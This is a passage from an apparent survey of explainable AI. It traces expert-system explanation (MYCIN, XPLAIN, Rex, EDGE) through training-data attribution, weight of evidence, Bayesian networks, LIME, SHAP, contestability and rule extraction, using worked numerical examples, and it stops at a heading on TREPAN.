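The theory took the most work. Swartout originally planned to describe the program's development by hand, because he expected automatic programming to be too difficult. His impression from one partly rebuilt program, which he called a conjecture, was that once the knowledge was in a suitable form, writing the program automatically was not much harder.

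He also considered working backward from a finished program to the reasons for it, which would make it possible to explain programs written without explanation in mind. But he concluded that the analysis would need a domain model and principles about as large as XPLAIN's, and that it would often find several possible reasons for the same code, with no record to decide between them. A trained neural network is a finished program of this kind, and usually nobody has written a theory for it.

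### What a trained network keeps of its own making

Developers can also keep a record of training. If they save the training examples, their order and intermediate copies of the parameters, they can work out which examples led to which adjustments. The parameters themselves contain no references to the examples. Unlike XPLAIN's record, which linked each piece of code to a fact and a principle, a training record links adjustments only to examples.

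Training-data attribution uses this link to score each training example by how much it contributed to a particular output. (Feature attribution instead scores the inputs of the case being explained.) The most direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see how the output changes.

Suppose a garage wants to predict how clogged a fuel filter is, as a percentage, from its age in years. The model multiplies the age by a single number w, and the garage has three records. The value of w that minimises the sum of squared errors is the sum of age × clogging divided by the sum of the squared ages, or 290/21 = 13.8. The model therefore predicts that a three-year-old filter is 41.4% clogged. The table shows how many percentage points each record contributes to this prediction.

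| Record | Prediction without it | Actual contribution | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year old, 10% clogged | 42.0% | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 years old, 20% clogged | 44.1% | −2.7 | −2.2 |
| 4 years old, 60% clogged | 30.0% | +11.4 | +2.7 |

Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document it has read, so researchers usually estimate the contributions. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a formula from statistics for this purpose:

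contribution of z ≈ −(1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is the direction in which moving the parameters increases the error on example z. H describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained parameters, and ∇f describes how a small change in the parameters affects the output. If L is half the squared error, the formula gives −(1/3) × 3 × (1/7) × (−19.05) = 2.7 for the third record.

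The actual contribution is more than four times as large. The formula assumes that removing one example leaves the curvature almost unchanged, but the oldest filter accounts for 16 of the 21 units in the sum of squared ages. A single document rarely has so much weight in a large training set. But neural networks break other assumptions. For example, their training usually stops before the error reaches a minimum.

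Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, noted that estimates of how removing training data affects large networks often correlated only weakly with the true effects. Their method calculates how a small change in each example's weight would have carried through the entire training run, and its predictions came close to the results of retraining. This makes the attribution more faithful, but the method requires access to the training procedure as well as the finished model.

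Even when an output is accurately attributed to training text, that text may not contain evidence for it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) traced facts stated by a model with 8 billion parameters through more than 160 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. Its method was the best of those compared at finding passages that influenced the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Some influential passages had only made certain names or types of answer more likely. The influential passages and those containing the fact overlapped more in larger models with more training.

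OLMoTrace, a tool released in 2025 by the Allen Institute for AI, extends the keyword approach by searching trillions of tokens of training text for exact matches with a language model's output. It displays the matches within seconds. A match shows that the training data contained the same words, but not that the model would have answered differently without them.

Even a perfect attribution is not a justification, as the record of the garage's oldest filter shows. We can easily retrain without this record, so we know exactly how much it raised the prediction. But if the car had been running on dirty petrol, the record would be a poor guide to other cars, and its contribution would still be 11.4 points. The mechanic can use attribution to find which record to check, but needs to know what clogs filters to decide whether that record is relevant to the next customer's car.

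The pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk has the same problem on a larger scale. Attribution would presumably list the records of asthmatic patients who survived. Those records are accurate and did shape the output, but the list would not show how treatment affected the patients' survival.

UNIMEM, an early program described by Mitchell and colleagues, searched the voting records of members of the US Congress for patterns, such as Midwestern members supporting farm subsidies, and then tried to explain each pattern from a domain theory. A similar check might have flagged the asthma pattern as suspicious, since a theory of lung disease would not explain why asthma would protect against pneumonia. Finding the real reason for the pattern would have required a theory that also covered how hospitals treat asthmatic patients.

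## Fitting an explanation to the person who asks

XPLAIN and the Explainable Expert Systems project improved the explanations that programs could give. But an explanation that satisfies a specialist may mean little to a student, and MYCIN gave both the same answer. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe give the example of a user who asks MYCIN about treating *Pseudomonas* in the blood with the antibiotic carbenicillin. MYCIN replies with a ranked list of drugs in which carbenicillin appears only in combination with a second antibiotic. The rule behind the answer doesn't mention that the two drugs strengthen each other against serious infections, which a specialist knows but a student may not.

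### What MYCIN could not tell from a question

MYCIN had what Wallis and Shortliffe call "a limited sense of discourse". It could adjust an answer to the topic under discussion, but it had no record of what the user knew or wanted. It also left the user to choose the level of detail. Users could skip several steps at once by adding a number to the WHY command, as in WHY 4, but they seldom did because they had to pick the number.

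Even the one-word question "Why?" caused trouble. MYCIN always took it to mean "Why do you want this information?" According to Clancey, Davis acknowledged that the program lacked the knowledge to answer it in any other sense. Paris shows how much this matters with the Lisp adviser. The adviser has just explained that it is trying to make the user's code easier to maintain, that it does so by applying changes that improve maintainability, and that replacing `setq` with `setf` is one of them. If the user now types "Why?", the question could mean:

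- Why does replacing `setq` with `setf` make the code easier to maintain?
- Why use changes of this kind to make the code easier to maintain?
- Why try to make the code easier to maintain at all?

MYCIN would have used the third meaning, because its WHY command always moved up to the next goal. Paris argues that most people would mean the first, because it concerns the program's last statement.

### Choosing which links of a chain to show

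Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that adjusted its explanations to a user model, a description of the user stored in the program. Theirs consisted mainly of one number: users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The builders also gave each medical concept a score for complexity and another for importance. To explain a chain of causes, the program selected concepts by three rules:

1. Always mention the two ends of the chain.
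2. Mention a concept if its complexity lies between the user's level and an upper limit, normally two points higher. A request for more detail raises the limit by another two points.
3. Mention a concept, however simple or complex, if its importance is at least two points above the user's level.

The program then linked the selected concepts directly, skipping any concepts in between. The table applies the rules to the prototype's example of how overactive parathyroid glands (small glands in the neck that control calcium) cause kidney stones. The level 6 answer comes from an earlier report on the project, Wallis and Shortliffe's *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (1981).

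| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Level 3 | Level 3, more detail | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| More cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule in cells) | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that dissolve bone) | 8 | 1 | | | Shown |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | Shown | Shown |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
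| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | | Shown | Shown |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Shown | Shown | Shown |

A novice at level 3 therefore learns only that the glands raise blood calcium and that this causes the stones. A more knowledgeable user at level 6 gets five links instead of two. High blood calcium would be too simple to mention to that user under the second rule, but the explanation includes it because its importance is 8.

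The rules work less well at the ends of the scale. At level 10, no concept is complex or important enough to qualify, so the program would show a leading expert only that overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. Asking for more detail would not help, because that raises only the upper limit. At level 1, the third rule admits anything with an importance of 3 or more, so a complete beginner would get five links, including bone breakdown, which the program leaves out for the novice at level 3. The builders could have adjusted the scores, but they would have had to check the effect on every kind of user.

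When two concepts were simple but the rule linking them was too complex for the user, the prototype also added a short stored explanation of the mechanism. For example, bilirubin is a pigment that forms when red blood cells break down, so a high level in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus is losing red blood cells. The program explained how the pigment passes from the fetus's blood into the fluid. It then listed other possible sources that make the finding inconclusive, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury.

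Wallis and Shortliffe knew that fixed scores were a limitation. They noted that biochemical details matter little for understanding most hormone disorders, but equally complex details are essential for understanding diseases in which the body cannot store or use sugar properly. A single rating also treats a user as equally expert in everything. They suggested giving users separate ratings for different subjects and having the program correct these if a user unexpectedly asked about something it had listed as familiar, but the prototype had neither feature.

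### Answering "Huh?"

A more detailed user model takes more work to build and can be wrong in more ways. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, argued that a program could manage with a poor model if it could recover from a failed explanation. People do this all the time. In one conversation that Moore recorded, a teacher explains a programming assignment to a student, who responds with "Oh... uh... uh..." The teacher's model of the student is evidently imperfect, and the response gives little to go on, but the teacher tries another approach and the student then asks a more precise question.

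To recover in the same way, a program needs a record of what its last answer was meant to achieve. Moore and her colleagues built a text planner that composed each answer from a goal, such as "the user knows this concept", and a library of strategies for reaching it. The planner saved the goal, the chosen strategy, the alternatives it had not tried and any assumptions about the user. This record described the design of the explanation, much as XPLAIN's record described the design of the program.

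The Lisp adviser used this planner. Before the conversation began, it scanned the user's code and added the functions it found there, along with related concepts, to a list of things the user probably knew. The published dialogue then runs as follows:

1. The adviser recommends replacing `setq` with `setf`, and the user types "Why?" The answer mentions that `setf` works with any "generalized variable", which means any storage location that a program can reach through a suitable function.
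2. This term is not on the list of familiar concepts. The adviser is set to give brief answers, so it uses the term anyway and records the assumption that the user knows it.
3. The user types "Huh?" The adviser searches its saved plan for a likely cause, finds the assumption and adopts the goal of explaining the term.
4. Three strategies are available. Placing the term in a broader class would draw on two concepts the user knows, and so would giving examples. Generalising from a simple variable would draw on four, so the adviser tries that.
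5. The user types "Huh?" again. The adviser has no doubtful assumption to blame this time, so it treats the whole explanation as a failure. A recovery rule recommends examples, and it gives two that involve functions from the user's own code.

When a user asks an ambiguous "Why?", the adviser uses the same record to find the statement its last answer focused on, and explains that statement.

Recovery is harder if the user model wrongly lists a term as familiar. The adviser then has no assumption to revisit, so it tries to plan the whole explanation again. If it runs out of strategies, it displays a menu of questions it can answer, including "What is a generalized variable?" The user has to recognise the problem, but the conversation can continue.

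Silence is a less reliable signal than "Huh?" If the user asks nothing further after the adviser explains a concept, the adviser may add the concept to its list of what the user knows. But it cannot tell from silence whether the user has understood or given up. If the user has given up, later explanations may rely on a concept the user never grasped.

Alison Cawsey's program EDGE, which taught people about simple electrical circuits, let users interrupt its explanations. It planned the main topics in advance and filled in the details as it went, pausing after each sentence so that the user could choose a response from a menu. If the user asked about a topic that came later in the plan, EDGE could reply, "We'll be getting to that in a moment." *Generating Interactive Explanations* describes the design, which plans the content and the conversation separately so that the program can deal with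 an interruption and then resume.

The adviser's different answers could all be faithful, as XPLAIN's were, and still be selective. To persuade a user to make a change, the planner looked for goals that the change served and preferred those the user already shared. Suppose the adviser recommended a change both to make the code easier to maintain and to meet a company rule. It would tend to mention only maintenance to a user who had asked for maintainable code. If that user objected to the company rule, they would not learn from the explanation that it had played a part.

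### Retelling the solution

Michael Wick and William Thompson went further and separated the explanation from the reasoning. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they objected that most explanation facilities suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it, because they displayed little more than a trace of the system's reasoning. Their program Rex treated explanation as a separate problem. It started from the expert system's line of reasoning, but could reorganise it substantially and add other knowledge of the subject to produce a separate line of explanation.

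Wick (1994) points out in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* that human experts do something similar. They remember only part of how they solved a problem, so they fill the gaps with related knowledge, for example from textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may be one reason people explain things so well.

Suppose the car program diagnoses a clogged filter by elimination. The battery, the spark plugs and the fuel pump have all passed their tests, there is petrol in the tank, and the filter is the only part left on its list. A driver may find an account of these steps tedious and learn little from it. A reconstructed explanation could instead be that the engine spluttered before it stopped, that spluttering is a sign of too little fuel, and that a clogged filter restricts the flow. This explanation is shorter and shows how the fault produces the symptom.

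Suppose the mechanic misread the pump test and the pump is faulty. The original line of reasoning shows that the diagnosis depended on this test, so the mechanic can repeat it. The reconstructed explanation does not mention the pump. A faulty pump also starves an engine of fuel, so everything in the explanation about spluttering and fuel flow is true even though the diagnosis is wrong.

Reconstruction is therefore a post-hoc explanation in the sense now used for learned models. Wick proposed that if a system's real strategy was too complicated for a user, the explanation could substitute a more understandable one. Engineers can then choose the most effective method of reasoning even if users can't follow it. However, the user may check every step of an argument that the program never used. The explanation can serve as a justification if it is clearly presented as a separate argument for the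 conclusion, but presenting it as an account of the program's reasoning would be misleading.

A second line of argument can also serve as a check. Wick observed that people often notice a mistake while explaining a problem to someone else, and he wanted expert systems to benefit similarly. For example, trying to justify a rule that a program had learned from experience might reveal exceptions to it. But the check is only useful if the second argument can fail. A program that starts from a conclusion and searches for plausible support will often find some, even when the conclusion is wrong. An independent check also needs enough knowledge to solve the original problem, so the builders have to supply much of the expertise twice.

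Wick recalls heated discussions at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation was a primary task for an expert system. Most participants at a 1993 workshop agreed that it was, but they endorsed reconstruction only for some kinds of user. Someone debugging the program would still need the trace.

### Contrasts and selected causes

Moore and Cawsey both studied transcripts of people explaining things. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) drew on a much larger body of research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argued that most researchers in explainable AI had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the social sciences already had better answers.

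One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than some alternative, which he calls the foil, even if they don't name it. The best answer depends on the foil. If a driver asks why the mechanic suspects the filter rather than the battery, the spluttering is a good answer because it indicates a fuel problem. If the driver has the fuel pump in mind instead, the relevant fact is that the pump passed its test, since a faulty pump would also cause spluttering.

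Researchers have also found that people rarely expect a full list of causes and usually pick one or two, often the most unusual. An investigator explaining a house fire mentions the dropped cigarette and not the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed both. A foil makes the selection easier, because people can leave out any cause that the event and the foil share.

Older systems had anticipated parts of this account:

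| Miller's point | What older systems did | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| People want contrasts. | MYCIN answered "why not" questions. BLAH, a program from 1980, gave the differences between alternatives before the similarities. | A way to infer an alternative that the user had not named |
| People select a few causes. | Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype left out links that were too simple or too complex for the user. | A way to favour causes that were unusual in the particular case |
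| Explanation is a conversation. | The Lisp adviser and EDGE responded to follow-up questions. | Free conversation, since users had to rely on restricted language or menus |

MYCIN's "why not" answers explained why it had rejected a diagnosis but did not compare that diagnosis with the one it had accepted. The Lisp adviser could work out which statement a "Why?" referred to, but that is different from working out which alternative the user had in mind. Selection in the kidney-stone example depended on fixed scores, so high blood calcium had an importance of 8 for every patient, however surprising it was.

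Wallis and Shortliffe were right, however, to leave out what the user already knew. Mueller and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, under which people expect a speaker to be relevant and say no more than necessary. Explaining something obvious can therefore confuse listeners, because it suggests that they have misunderstood it.

Miller also concluded that people generally find causes more helpful than probabilities, even when the probabilities are accurate. MYCIN's builders had not anticipated this, and their program attached a number to most of its conclusions. The explanation about bilirubin came closer to what Miller recommended, because it conveyed uncertainty by naming other possible causes.

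Contrasts and causes may be less common in everyday explanation than Miller's account suggests. Johnson and Johnson (1992), in *Explanation Facilities and Interactive Systems*, observed experts helping novices with practical tasks. Most of the explanations simply provided information, 17% described a causal mechanism, and even fewer drew a contrast. Miller was mainly concerned with answers to "why" questions, whereas the novices also needed to learn what things were and how to use them. An expert may also answer an implied contrast without stating it. The result therefore does not contradict Miller, but it suggests that a program built only to supply causes and contrasts would miss much of what a novice needs.

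In the same study, causal explanations came mostly at the end of a task, when the novice wanted to know why something had happened. The experts usually began by finding out what the novice already knew, which supports the idea of a user model. Johnson and Johnson also reviewed the existing explanation programs and found very few experiments that tested whether the programs' output helped anyone. They wrote that without such evidence, claims of better explanations should be treated as "vacuous".

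## Explaining a score by the weight of each piece of evidence

Some expert systems calculated with probabilities, so they had no chain of rules to trace, justify or retell. One was Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases from tissue samples. It related more than 60 diseases to more than 130 features using over 14,000 probabilities, most of them an expert's estimates (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, 1992). The pathologist entered the features seen under the microscope, and the program recalculated the probability of every disease.

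Pathfinder explained its advice by showing how a finding would shift the balance between two diseases, whereas MYCIN answered WHY by showing the rule behind its question. In one case, Pathfinder recommended looking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. A bar graph compared the two most likely diagnoses, early AIDS and a benign condition called florid follicular hyperplasia. It showed that the presence of the cells would shift the balance strongly towards AIDS, while their absence would shift it slightly towards hyperplasia.

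### Weights that add up

The standard measure of such a shift is the weight of evidence, which Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace back to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878. It is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight of e for h = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Here P(e | h) is the probability of finding e if hypothesis h is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The weights are convenient because they add up, provided we express probabilities as odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

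log odds after the evidence = log odds before + sum of the weights

Suppose 10% of the cars that come to a garage have a clogged filter. Spluttering is six times as common in those cars as in the others, and a recent service is half as common. A car arrives that splutters and has had a recent service.

| | Effect on the odds | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence (10%) | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
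| Spluttering | × 6 | +1.79 |
| Recent service | × 0.5 | −0.69 |
| After the evidence (25%) | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |

The evidence as a whole favours a clogged filter, but the filter is probably fine because clogged filters are uncommon. The calculation shows the weight of the evidence separately from how common clogs are, instead of merging them into a final probability. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues see this as an advantage because people, including experts, often neglect how common something is before considering the evidence. But when they interviewed ten machine learning practitioners who had used a tool based on these weights, some struggled with the idea of a prior probability, although most could use the tool.

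The same finding can therefore lead to different conclusions in different places. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes a program for diagnosing heart defects in newborn babies. A report that the left side of the heart was enlarged raised the probability of one defect from 22% to 64%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 6.3. In a hospital where only 10% of such babies had the defect, the same report would raise the probability to 41%.

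### Findings that depend on each other

Suppose the driver and a passenger both report spluttering, but the passenger is only repeating what the driver said. Adding both weights would multiply the odds by 36 and give a probability of 80%. The correct figure is 40%, because the second report adds no information. Weights can simply be added only if the findings are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Statisticians call a program that always assumes this independence "naive" or even "idiot's Bayes". Spiegelhalter and colleagues write that early experiments with such a program for heart defects were disappointing.

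One remedy is to calculate each weight given the findings already counted. The passenger's report then has a weight of zero, and the total is correct. However, the explanation depends on the order of the findings. If the passenger's report comes first, it gets the whole 1.79 and the driver's gets zero.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues instead used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct influences. Their network had 20 variables and needed 230 numbers. Such a network can handle dependent findings correctly, but its conclusions are harder to explain.

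Henrion and Druzdzel (1990), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, give a small example. Harry is visiting a new acquaintance and starts to sneeze, either because he is getting a cold or because he is allergic to a cat. He then notices small paw prints on the furniture, and later hears a small dog barking next door. The probabilities in their network give these results:

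| What Harry knows | Probability of a cold |
|---|---|
| He is sneezing | 52% |
| He is sneezing, and there are paw prints | 27% |
| He is sneezing, there are paw prints, and a dog is barking | 45% |

The weight of the barking depends on the paw prints. Without them, the barking would have no bearing on whether Harry has a cold, but with them it more than doubles the odds.

Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about this problem and turned the two strategies they heard into methods of explanation. One method follows the evidence from variable to variable and reports only whether each becomes more or less likely. The barking makes a dog more likely, the dog accounts for the paw prints, a cat and an allergy become less likely, and so a cold becomes more likely. The other method compares a few complete stories. In one story, Harry has a cold and the dog left the prints. In the other,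 he has no cold, and there is also a cat that set off his allergy. Comparing these two gives a 41% probability of a cold, close to the exact 45%. The approximation can be very inaccurate if it omits a likely story.

Later methods also had to decide which findings to explain together. The program in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) compares the combined effect of two findings with the product of their separate effects. Suppose a lamp lights only if two coins both land heads. The odds that it is lit start at 1 to 3, and learning that one coin landed heads triples them to 1 to 1. Tripling them again would give 3 to 1, or 75%, but two heads make it certain that the lamp is lit. The findings interact, so the program presents them as a single argument. If the combined effect differs from the product by less than a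 chosen threshold, the program presents the findings separately, strongest first.

Sevilla and colleagues tested their explanations on 25 people, mostly computer scientists and engineers, and excluded four who had misunderstood or rushed the task. Participants rated the new explanations 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand the reasoning. They gave 3.15 to the earlier method in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues, 2020), which lists the significant findings first and adds the intermediate steps on request. These scores measure how well people felt they understood a small textbook network. The calculation behind the new explanations is approximate. Across seven networks, its probabilities differed from a standard algorithm's by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and it tended to overstate the strength of the evidence.

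### LIME

To calculate a weight of evidence, a program needs the probability of a finding under each hypothesis. Most learned models for diagnosis or credit provide only the reverse, an output for given inputs. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the missing probabilities from data, but the best-known methods of the 2010s don't need them. They produce feature attributions by changing a model's inputs and observing how the output changes.

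Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Choose the case to explain.
2. Generate many altered versions of it, such as the same car with an older filter or with the battery light on.
3. Run the model on each version and record the outputs.
4. Fit a simple linear model to these outputs, using only a few inputs and giving the most importance to the versions closest to the original.
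5. Present the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

For the three-input car model and the spluttering car with a four-year-old filter, if we vary only the filter's age, from three to five years, the best-fitting straight line rises by about 15 percentage points a year. If we vary it from zero to eight years, the line rises by only 12 points a year, because the model's curve flattens towards both ends. Both lines are reasonable summaries of the model, so the user of LIME has to choose how far from the original case to vary the inputs.

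The altered versions may also be unrealistic. LIME ignores correlations between inputs when it generates these versions, as Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar (2020) point out in *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility*. For example, LIME might test a van that had stood unused for four years, the case on which the delivery company's three equally accurate models disagreed. The explanation would then depend partly on outputs that the training data did not constrain.

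A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but gives unbiased results when it detects artificial cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists instability and this kind of "fairwashing" as LIME's main limits.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, deals with the problem of order that arose with the driver and the passenger. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Each input's share is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

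Under MYCIN's combining rule, two rules with certainty factors of 0.3 and 0.4 give a combined factor of 0.58, which is less than their sum of 0.7.

| Order | Gain from the 0.3 rule | Gain from the 0.4 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 rule first | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 rule first | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The two shares add up to 0.58. For n inputs, the share of input i is:

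φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are available. The second bracket is the gain from adding input i to S. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two rules, this proportion is one half for each set S.

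A model with n inputs has 2ⁿ sets of inputs, which is more than a billion when n is 30. SHAP programs therefore use shortcuts for certain kinds of model, such as decision trees, and estimate the shares for others.

The averages also don't show how the inputs interact. A program that simply adds 0.24 for one rule and 0.34 for the other would have the same Shapley values as MYCIN, but removing the weaker rule would lower that program's total by 0.24 and MYCIN's by only 0.18. Someone who had only the Shapley values therefore could not predict what removing a rule would do.

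*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) similarly concludes that SHAP scores for learned models can be connected to the prediction only if the inputs do not interact strongly. It proposes attaching a card to each explanation that states in ordinary language what a user may and may not conclude from the explanation. For a medical diagnosis, the card would include information about interactions and several SHAP explanations to show how stable they are.

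### Compared with what?

A MYCIN rule that has not fired contributes nothing, so it is easy to calculate the result without it. A learned model needs a value for every input, so an input such as the filter's age cannot be left out. SHAP therefore replaces missing inputs with values from one or more reference cases, known as the baseline. The choice of baseline can reverse the explanation. The car model's score is −2.4 + 0.3s + 0.8y − 1.5b, which gives 1.1 for the spluttering car with the four-year-old filter. The table shows how SHAP divides this score using two different reference cars, neither of which splutters.

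| | Reference car with a new filter and no battery light | Reference car with a five-year-old filter and the battery light on |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the reference car | −2.4 | 0.1 |
| Spluttering | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Four-year-old filter | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| No battery light | 0 | +1.5 |
| Score of the car | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The filter's age is by far the main reason to suspect the filter when the comparison is with the first car, but a reason not to suspect it when the comparison is with the second. Both columns are correct because they use different reference cars. The reference car is the foil in Miller's sense. SHAP programs usually average over many cases from the training data, which makes the choice of reference less arbitrary but the foil harder to describe to a user.

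Different methods can disagree for a similar reason. LIME estimates what would happen if the battery light came on. If it tests this car with the light on and off, it gives the light a coefficient of about −0.35, larger in magnitude than the coefficient for spluttering or for one year of the filter's age. SHAP with the first reference car gives the light a score of zero, because it compares this car with the reference and the light is off in both.

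A method from Kary Främling's doctoral thesis in the 1990s reports two numbers instead of a single score. As Anjomshoae and colleagues explain, an input's "importance" is the share of the full output range that it can cover, and its "utility" is the position of the current output within the part it covers. The battery light can move the car's probability between 0.40 and 0.75, so its importance is 0.35. The light is off, which puts the probability at the top of that range, so its utility is 1. The filter's age has an importance of 0.88 and a utility of 0.73 if we let it vary from zero to eight years, but a different range would change both figures. Främling developed the method to explain a neural network's recommendations for a waste disposal site in France, where local residents would want to know the reasons.

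LIME and SHAP were still widely used in 2026, and researchers were looking for ways to check them. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses weight of evidence, the older measure, as a standard for judging newer attributions.

### Can an attribution reveal a wrong decision?

People who are refused a loan may want an explanation so that they can challenge the refusal. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that attributions are useless for this, because anyone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation, not the model. That is fair for LIME, which presents the coefficients of a separate linear model, but too strong for exact Shapley values, which are calculated from the model's own outputs. Still, some of those outputs are for artificial cases, and they don't show the steps between the model's input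 and output.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine the question more precisely in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They assume the case most favourable to the applicant, where the explanation conflicts with a rule of thumb that is true. For example, LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would increase an applicant's chance of approval, when larger loans are harder to repay. They prove that if LIME's linear model fits the lending model closely enough, such a conflict means that the lending model's estimate is wrong for some case near the applicant's, but not necessarily for the applicant.

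An invented bank that lends only when the probability of repayment is above 80% shows why.

| Loan requested | True probability of repayment | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| €9,000 | 54% | 50% |
| €10,000 | 52% | 52% |
| €11,000 | 50% | 54% |

The model's estimate rises with the size of the loan, although it should fall, and LIME would show this. But the estimate for an applicant who asked for €10,000 is exactly right, and the bank was right by its own standard to refuse all three loans.

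Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a very similar applicant who would have received the loan. If both applicants should have received the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but the wrong one may be the other applicant's. Anchors, which looks for conditions sufficient for the decision, can also show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models make some errors near any given case, so such an error is weak evidence for overturning a decision.

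They identify three kinds of evidence that would be stronger:

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Suppose seven of ten such models would refuse the loan and three would approve it. If refusal is correct, three models are wrong, and if approval is correct, seven are. A model chosen at random from the ten therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.
- **Incorrect data.** The applicant shows that the bank has recorded a false income or someone else's debts, and that the model would have approved the loan with the correct figures.
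- **Information the model did not have.** A student whom a program accuses of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

An attribution provides none of these, although it can help with the second by showing which recorded facts are worth checking. It may also support a complaint about the decision maker's standards themselves, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues consider only whether a decision meets those standards. An applicant who learned that the bank's model relied on sex could object to that without having to prove that the model had misjudged her. Her argument would depend on a faithful attribution, and a bank with something to hide has a reason to prevent one.

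The proofs also assume that the rule of thumb is true of the cases the model describes, and an attribution cannot confirm this. If LIME were applied to the pneumonia model, it would correctly show that asthma lowered the estimated risk. That effect conflicts with medical knowledge, but the estimates could be accurate for the patients in the records. Whether asthma should lower the next patient's estimate depends on how the hospital will treat that patient, which the attribution leaves out.

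## Turning a trained model into rules

An attribution explains only one case. A garage that knows how much the filter's age added to one car's score still can't predict what the model will do with the next. A rule such as "if the filter is more than three years old and the battery light is off, suspect the filter" covers every car that meets its conditions. This rule holds for the three-input car model, and a mechanic can read, apply and dispute it. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to describe trained models with the kind of rules that experts once wrote by hand.

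### Reading rules from the weights

If all of a network's inputs are yes-or-no facts, a finite set of rules can describe its behaviour exactly. Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996) gives an example of a network with five inputs and no hidden layer. The network adds up the weights of its true inputs and answers yes if the total exceeds 9.

| Input | A | B | C | D | E |
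|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Three rules cover every case in which it answers yes:

- A, B and C are true.
- A and B are true, and E is false.
- A and C are true, and E is false.

To check the second rule, we assume the worst case for the inputs it leaves out. A and B give 10, and neither C nor D can lower the total, so the answer is always yes. The rule needs the condition on E because the total could fall to 6 without it.

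The number of possible rules is the main difficulty. Each input can appear in a rule as true, appear as false or be absent, so n inputs give 3ⁿ possible rules. That is 243 for this network but about 7 × 10²³ for 50 inputs. The signs of the weights narrow the search. An input with a positive weight can only push the total towards yes, so no rule for yes needs that input to be false. This leaves 2ⁿ possible rules, which is 32 for this network but still about 10¹⁵ for 50 inputs.

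For networks with hidden layers, many methods treated each hidden neuron as a small network, found rules for when it was on, and chained the rules together. This assumes that a neuron is always fully on or fully off. It also produces conditions such as "hidden neuron 2 is on", which mean nothing to a physician or mechanic.

Other methods tested rules against the network as a whole. Stephen Gallant's method fixed the inputs that a rule mentioned, let all the others take any value, and calculated the range of values that each neuron could then have. If the network's answer was yes across the whole range, the method accepted the rule. It never accepted a false rule, but it could reject a true one because it let hidden neurons vary independently, even though they depend on the same inputs.

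### TREPAN

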